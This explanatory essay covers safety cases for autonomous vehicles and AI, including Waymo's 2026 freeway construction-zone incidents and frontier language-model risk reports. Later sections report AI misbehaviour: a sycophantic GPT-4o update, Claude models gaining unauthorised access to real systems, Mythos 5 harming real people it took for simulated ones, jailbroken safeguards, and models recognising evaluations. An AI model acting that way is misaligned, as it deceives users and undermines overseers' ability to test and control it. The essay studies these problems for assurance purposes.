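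In one simulated scene, some cones hid others and the detector missed several. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered, and the final opinion was more certain than the initial one but less favourable. A scene without violations increased belief. A short night scene left much of the uncertainty in place, which correctly indicates that the team needs more night driving.

These scenes show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that a fall in belief predicts danger. Two features of the rule could also mislead an operator.

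First, confidence can return quickly. In the invented example, belief gets back to 0.94 after 47 clean windows, or 470 images, which takes 47 seconds at ten images a second. A longer window or a heavier penalty would slow the recovery, but somebody has to choose these settings, and Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning.

The rule also counts an image with no cones in range as a success. If a car missed most of the cones at a construction site, its confidence level could therefore recover after a minute on a road with no cones. The team could fix this by ignoring images without cones. The same problem can affect any indicator that counts uneventful driving as success.

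### Confidence in each situation

*CUBICS* deals with part of this problem by keeping a separate record for each situation, so success on a clear day cannot raise confidence about a foggy dawn. It uses the same kind of opinion and combines the situations according to how often each occurs.

The researchers applied it to an object detector and a public collection of driving images. For people in the images, they obtained these results:

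| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector missed about three-quarters of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, but only 22 of the almost 25,000 people appeared in those conditions. Leaving them out would change the pooled recall by 0.04 percentage points, so someone monitoring only that figure would not notice the problem.

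When *CUBICS* combines the situations into one figure, recall is still 0.653, but the uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled estimate, because some situations have little data and the frequency of each situation is uncertain. An engineer can use the separate estimates to see which situations need a better model (low recall with little uncertainty) and which need more tests (high uncertainty). The car can avoid the situations that need more tests until those tests are done.

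The car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns an 80% probability to rain and the detector then misses someone, *CUBICS* records 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry weather. Systematic mistakes in identifying the situation do more harm. When the researchers deliberately recorded some clear-day results under foggy dawn, the foggy-dawn estimate became too favourable. A few wrong entries were enough to cause this because there was so little real evidence to outweigh them.

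*CUBICS* reacts more slowly than Herd and Heinemann's cone rule because it imposes no special penalty for a failure. It also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so its estimate for a detector can stay good long after the detector has got worse. A company could use the cone rule for immediate warnings and *CUBICS* for a monthly review. Neither method can estimate performance in a situation that nobody has defined.

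### False alarms and missing answers

Alert fatigue is a risk here too, as it was with the sepsis model. Suppose the stop-sign detector is allowed to miss one sign in 200 and the fleet passes 1,000 signs a week, so the company expects five misses a week. If it investigates whenever there are ten or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If the true miss rate doubles, that rises to about 54% of weeks, so the company typically finds out within two weeks.

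With 50 indicators like this one, the staff would face about 1.6 false alarms every week, even though the rate for a single indicator sounds acceptable. If they wait until an indicator has been bad for two weeks in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 20 weeks, but noticing the doubled miss rate takes just over five weeks on average.

Herd and Heinemann suggest a similar delay, in which nobody acts until a drop in confidence has lasted for a set time. This suits gradual wear, such as a clouding lens, but not cars that drive into work sites, where the company should act on the first case. The length of the delay should depend on how much harm could happen during it.

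Misses are also hard to count. Herd and Heinemann's simulator and the *CUBICS* images supplied the right answers, but a real car's log has no entry for a sign it missed. The company has several partial remedies:

- **Sampling:** people review a random selection of recordings. At one miss in 200, a review of 1,000 signs would find about five, so it is slow work.
- **Hindsight:** if a car detects a sign at 20 metres, software can check whether it should have detected it at 80. This cannot reveal a sign that the car never saw.
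- **Comparison with other records:** software compares the cars' routes with a map of stop signs or a list of road closures. This needs no labelled images, but it depends on an accurate list.
- **Proxies:** the company counts events that often accompany errors, such as sudden braking. A car that confidently drives past a sign may not brake at all.

The monitoring can also fail. If the closure list stops updating, the number of recorded violations will fall to zero, which can be mistaken for an improvement. Ratiu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that teams add indicators to monitor the existing indicators. In this case, one could be an alarm that goes off if no new closure appears for a week.

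### Approving later changes to the model

Monitoring often leads to a new version of the model, which can have faults of its own. Manufacturers might put off useful repairs if regulators had to review every change from the beginning, but without any review, the product would soon differ from the one regulators approved.

Since 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. Under FDA guidance on devices with AI, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

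For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it on images from two new cameras. The protocol could specify who labels the images, what share of diseased eyes each new version must detect, and how clinics return to the old version if something goes wrong.

If the protocol lets each version detect up to one percentage point fewer cases than the version before it, ten updates could lower detection from 95% to 85%, even though each passed its test. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images from time to time, so that repeated updates do not fit the model to one test.

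Such a plan covers changes the manufacturer makes. If a clinic moves its camera to a brighter room or stops sending patients to a specialist, the plan does not apply because the program is the same, but the safety claim may no longer hold. The manufacturer still needs to monitor the setting, and the clinic needs a reason to report such changes.

### Waymo's approach and its freeway service

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* describes its general approach to safety cases. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the argument covers hazards from the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The approach is close to a dynamic safety case because Waymo treats the decision to release a system as a prediction about its safety, which experience on the road should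 then confirm or correct.

Waymo has not published its safety case for freeways. Outsiders can compare the public record with the general approach, but they cannot tell which claims Waymo made about closed lanes or what evidence it had.

Members of the public could ride in Waymos on freeways from November 2025 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Problems began the following spring.

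| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Six entries into planned work zones, past ramp closure signs | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had measures for closures |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | A freeway pause, a recall and new software |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure | California's ban and a nationwide pause |
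| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic | As above |

The details of the first 13 entries come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the five entries on 19 April, and again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries. The monitoring worked in this respect, because Waymo noticed the violations and restricted the cars within a day or so.

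Finding the right remedy was harder. In April, the cars had failed to recognise signs for planned closures, so Waymo improved their awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, so these restrictions had either ended by then or did not cover that area. Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

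A measure of missed cones, like the one Herd and Heinemann tested, could detect only a failure to recognize the cones. If a car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, the detector's score remains high. The fault then lies in how the system ranks hazards, so the monitoring needs an indicator for the whole car, such as how often it enters closed lanes.

### The recall and the return to freeways

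Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. In it, Waymo promises improved software but gives few details. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could update them itself.

The amended report of 2 July gives the grounds for resuming. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The software is better at recognising freeway construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one.

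According to the NHTSA report, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. The report does not specify whether those first trips carried passengers. Holt reported that public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo quotes a company statement that the return would cover the whole service area, "including areas with construction", and reports that San Francisco and Los Angeles would follow within days.

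Neither the recall report nor that statement gives test results. The listed changes match the causes Waymo had identified, which is a good reason to expect some improvement. To judge how much, an outsider would need to know how often the new software had encountered a closed lane and what it did.

A few months without an entry would not have been enough to show that the new software worked either. In roughly six months of public freeway rides before the May pause, the 13 entries fell on three days, or about one such day every two months. Public rides then ran for 99 days from 29 July until the entries of 5 November. Even if the new software had made no difference, the chance of 99 days without an entry would have been about one in five. This estimate is rough because the amount of freeway driving and the number of closures both changed.

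The calculation counts days rather than cars because the cars' failures were not independent. All the cars ran the same system, and several met the same closures within hours. Since other cars may fail in the same place, a company that learns of the first entry quickly enough can route them away from that road. The time this takes would be a useful indicator.

Meanwhile, in August, California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved the vehicle. A change control plan would let some later changes go ahead without a new application, but here a larger design domain led to another review. That review concerned passengers, although workers are the people most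 exposed in a closed freeway lane.

### California's ban

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", based on repeated entries into active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* cites a DMV spokesperson, who noted that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the May entries. The DMV was therefore objecting to the inadequate remedy as well as the original fault.

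Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It nevertheless suspended freeway service in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars could still use ordinary streets, and freeway tests continued with trained specialists at the wheel.

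The absence of injuries is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. Even if the three entries on 5 November were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of injury would be 63% per entry. The true chance is probably far lower, but three entries are too few to show that.

The incident with the police vehicles on 6 November may expose a gap in the June remedy. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. But a traffic break, in which police cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them, can happen anywhere on a freeway. If there was no construction nearby, the improvement as Waymo described it would not have applied.

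Ten days after California's ban on robotaxis on freeways took effect, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported two new recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. By 30 November, the recalls covered 4,488 cars, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the freeway recall, possibly including some from the spring, and that Waymo had no final fix.

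The two recalls have different consequences for the safety case. Waymo can withdraw its claim about freeways and keep operating elsewhere. Police officers also direct traffic by hand on city streets, so the company cannot deal with that fault by staying off freeways.

### A good average and a bad context

Waymo's overall record is still strong. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a figure Potter cites. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Over that distance, luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

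But the figure is a weighted average over all driving, like the detector's error rate across different conditions. Each context contributes its share of the injury crashes that human drivers would have over the same miles, multiplied by Waymo's crash rate there relative to theirs. The sum is Waymo's overall relative rate, R, which is 0.18 for an 82% reduction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that freeway work zones account for 0.5% of the expected human crashes and that Waymo's cars crash there five times as often as people do.

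| | Share of expected human crashes | Waymo's rate relative to humans | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones | 0.5% | 5 | 0.025 |
| All other driving | 99.5% | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.18 |

The cars could therefore be five times as dangerous as human drivers in work zones and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. If they had no crashes anywhere else, they could be 36 times as dangerous there. The pooled recall in *CUBICS* masked the results on foggy images in the same way.

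Two features of the Waymo data make the average even less informative about closed lanes. Entering a closed lane without injuring anyone does not add to a count of injury crashes, so the three cars on US 101 would not have changed the figure. The data also end in June, after only about six months of public freeway rides and a pause that began on 19 May, so freeways probably made up a small part of the miles.

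None of this refutes the 82% figure, which is relevant to anyone deciding whether driverless taxis reduce injuries in a city. But safer driving on other streets does not protect a road worker behind a row of cones, so that worker needs a different claim, about what the cars do at those cones.

A freeway ban could itself cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on Waymo's injury rate on freeways, which can't be inferred from the overall average. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on driving near construction, would keep more of the benefit, but the cars could not reliably follow it because they had trouble recognising construction zones. Waymo could give them a list of planned closures, as it tried to do after April, but the list would omit lanes that crews close at short notice. Until the cars can recognise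 such closures themselves, a full freeway ban is the only one of these restrictions that would reliably keep them out of freeway construction zones.

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that this includes reliable detection of construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the department has given no timetable. "Reliable" still has to be defined by a number and a set of conditions. If the DMV asked for 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry, on varied sites, by day and night. It could stage many of these on test tracks or put specialists at the wheel, who can brake before the car reaches the workers.

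## General-purpose models with no fixed operating context

Waymo can test its cars in a closed freeway lane, the specific condition that worries California's regulators. A company that releases a general-purpose language model has no comparable list of conditions to test. One customer uses the model to draft a tenancy agreement, another to explain a blood test and a third to repair payroll software. If the model works as an agent, taking actions over many steps, customers also choose the software tools and accounts it can use.

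AMLAS is of limited help for general-purpose models, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for conventional components. Its first stage requires a description of the component's role in its host system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the system it will run in. Those developers would have little to write in that description.

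Developers of a general-purpose model can still describe who has access to it and on what terms, even when its operating context is not fixed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024), an early account of safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, uses "scope" to mean the range of conditions under which a case holds. The scope covers the system with its safeguards, the intended deployment and how long the case is valid. It also states which later changes, such as further training or wider access, would require a new case.

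A context claim for a general-purpose model might read: "Until 31 March, identified business customers can use this version of the model with these safeguards. They cannot retrain it or connect it to a payment system." The developer can enforce each part through its customers' accounts, and an auditor can check that it has. But the claim does not specify what customers will ask the model to do. The developer could complete the description by adding "anything a user may type", but this would not rule out any requests.

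Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose model individually, and suggest that safety cases may need a narrower scope. The three main options are to make a separate safety argument for each application, to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm in any of them, or to rely on safeguards that work across applications.

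### A separate case for each application

If the taxi company uses a language model to talk to passengers in stranded cars, most of the operating context is known again. The company owns the cars, knows the roads and decides whether the model can unlock the doors. A hazard analysis might find that the model could tell a passenger to get out on the side nearest the traffic. The company could then keep the doors on that side locked, or pass any question about leaving the car to staff.

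Habli and colleagues build their argument around the whole system. Their main claim is that the system is safe enough within its defined operating context and stays safe enough outside it. The second part is hard to support for a language model, because a passenger waiting for help with a delay can also ask it about chest pain.

Local knowledge matters in such a case. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how nurses give intravenous drugs in intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell a nurse to start the drug, and the doctor writes the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. A model developer is unlikely to discover this problem by testing only the model.

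The team responsible for an application often has less control over its model than the builders of a conventional component have over that component. In another of Habli and colleagues' examples, a program for treating sepsis recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. Researchers changed what the program learned from and how its training penalised errors, and the figure fell to 8%. A hospital that rents access to a language model usually cannot retrain it this way, so it has to put its controls outside the model.

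The supplier may also change the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that updates may happen outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot assume the tested version will stay in use. A fault in the supplier's serving software can also alter the answers. The taxi company could ask for a fixed version and notice of changes, and rerun its tests before each switch. Without such an agreement, its evidence may be about a model that its passengers no longer use.

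Lee and colleagues provide reusable templates for these arguments and illustrate them with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Many such tasks have no agreed correct answer, so teams often argue that the AI is no worse than the existing process. That comparison needs care because the existing process may never have been shown to be safe. For example, a model that matches human call handlers will give stranded passengers poor advice if the handlers do.

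Application cases also don't cover people who use a public chatbot directly. If someone at home asks it about their medicine, no hospital's safety case applies, and only the model's developer can make an argument that covers them.

### Limits on what the model can do

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) defines an inability argument as an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. If a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack even with an expert's help, the developer does not need to know which customers might try to use it for one. Habli and colleagues describe a broad shift in technical AI safety work from context to capability, as developers look for dangerous abilities before release. They accept that some abilities, such as undermining human oversight, are a concern wherever the model runs.

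Even a claim about what a model is able to do depends on context. Google DeepMind has suggested that one dangerous capability is significantly enabling a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues object that the model cannot cause this harm on its own, because someone must want to cause it and have the resources to use the information. A claim that the model gives no significant help is therefore partly a claim about what such people already know and can buy.

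A claim that a model cannot do a task also depends on the tools and the number of attempts available to it. A model that fails at a task in an ordinary chat may succeed with a search engine, a programming tool and a hundred attempts. Lee and colleagues note that behaviour can change markedly with prompts or further training, and that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Such a claim therefore needs either limits on tools, time and later training, or evidence that the developer tried harder to get the model to succeed than any likely user would.

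Good evidence of a model's limits becomes harder to find as models improve and fail fewer tasks, because a solved task shows only that a model's abilities extend at least that far. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

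### Safeguards and monitoring

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but argues that other measures will prevent it. The developer might block dangerous requests, restrict an agent's tools, or use software to stop harmful actions. Habli and colleagues combine this with the inability argument. For each dangerous capability, a team shows either that the model cannot produce an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

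Controls need testing against people who try to defeat them. Habli and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes, in which prompts designed to bypass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards led it to help with potentially harmful requests. A filter's success with ordinary customers may therefore be weak evidence that it will work against hostile ones.

Monitoring is attractive for general-purpose agents because it happens during actual use, including uses nobody predicted. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

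A monitor has an operational context too. If a service handles 10 million agent tasks a week and one in every 100,000 involves a harmful action, there are about 100 harmful actions a week, and a monitor that catches 99% of them misses about one. If the harmful actions move to a kind of work in which the monitor catches only 80%, it misses about 20, even though its original test result may have been correct for the tasks in that test.

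The evidence that monitors use may also deteriorate. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable across the institute's tests of unreleased models. They found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore needs to retest the monitor with each new model, even if the monitor and the customers stay the same.

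### An update that passed its tests

An ordinary change to a model can cause trouble even when no dangerous technical ability is involved. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and too ready to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account the following week, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release included none specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which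 can reward answers that please people.

OpenAI also acknowledged that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery is a minor annoyance when someone shares a birthday poem, but it is much more serious when they describe a delusion or a plan to stop taking medicine. The operational profile had changed, and the tests gave too little weight to the uses where agreement could do the most harm.

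In a safety case, the testers' unease would have been a defeater that OpenAI had to resolve before release. To do so, OpenAI would have needed a way to measure sycophancy in realistic conversations. The small trial could not measure it because users' approval was part of the problem.

OpenAI could at least undo the change quickly because it runs the model on its own servers. A developer that lets people download a model cannot withdraw the copies they already have, so a safety case for such a release cannot depend on withdrawal.

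### When a model recognises a test

Trustworthiness is the third type of argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, alongside inability and control. This is the argument that a model able to cause harm can be trusted not to. Much of the evidence comes from the model's behavior in tests, so the argument also needs a claim that the model will behave the same way once deployed.

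Some models recognise tests, which undermines that claim. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests of an aware model can still provide good evidence if the model is invariant.

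Awareness of being tested is now common in at least some evaluations. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result.

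Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. As cheema reports, 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

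If a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful actions is about 0.3%. But if it suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves without suspicion, and the bound from those 40 alone is about 7%. The other 960 results still count if the team has separate evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior. They also count for any real use in which the model is equally suspicious.

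More tests of the same kind would add little. The team could make its tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or compare the model's behaviour in matched cases that differ only in how obvious the test is. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic encourages the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The matched comparison would show how far Anthropic has achieved this aim.

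A model can also mistake reality for a test. Test environments sometimes fail to isolate the model, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate case in which Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

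Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight.

### Safety engineers' criticism of frontier safety cases

Some safety engineers think that frontier model developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system leaves service.

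Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence for that. An assurance case that relies mainly on finding nothing wrong with a finished model lacks evidence about how the model was developed. They would include decisions about training data, the model's design and the developer's organisation, and a log of hazards with the measures taken against each.

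They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Frontier developers and researchers justify using safety cases partly by the record of such cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but they cannot rely on that record if they leave out the practices behind it.

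Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that frontier safety cases include monitoring after release. They also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. The researchers they criticize can reasonably reply that safety arguments for language models have to rely more on late tests. Engineers can predict most of what an engine will do from its drawings, but developers learn what a language model can do largely by testing it after training. These researchers can also argue that if a model really is unable to do something, that remains true however carelessly its developers trained it.

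But a model's training history affects whether its test results are credible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A record of what the developer rewarded during training would help answer that question, whereas a test of the finished model may not, so Feakins and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

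Habli and co-authors offer less on context. Their GSN example leaves the percentages and the operational context for the developer to fill in, and suggests "deployed publicly via an API" as one possible context. An API lets outside programmers build the model into their own software, so this context includes almost any task. Habli also helped to write AMLAS and the BIG argument, so a trial by people outside that group would be a useful test of whether the York methods work better on a frontier model.

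### Which claim carried Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the different kinds of argument work together. One part uses eight numbered claims to address misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act against its developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. Because the report covers many uses at once, it mainly divides context into use inside Anthropic and use by customers. It rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

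In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards.

| Kind of claim | Anthropic's claim | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
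| Inability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited ability was the main reason to think the risk low |
| Trustworthiness | Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Control | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment | Monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested |

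The assessment of monitoring drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so an outside reader could have formed too favourable a view. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

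The conclusion may not last because it rests on what the model is unable to do. A new model could have the same safeguards and equally good test results but be too capable for the argument to work. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models get larger. It also recognises that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, which would weaken the evidence of trustworthiness needed if inability no longer supported the conclusion.

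In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It applied the same assessment to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This saves work while new models resemble the old ones, but the scope has to end before models become capable enough to invalidate the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

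Anthropic's numbered claims are easier to examine than a general assurance of safety, but some are hard to prove wrong. For example, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and no single observation would clearly contradict that. Cotra similarly complains that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic could attach a measurement to each claim, such as the share of planted harmful actions that its monitors catch, and state the result at which it would restrict the model.
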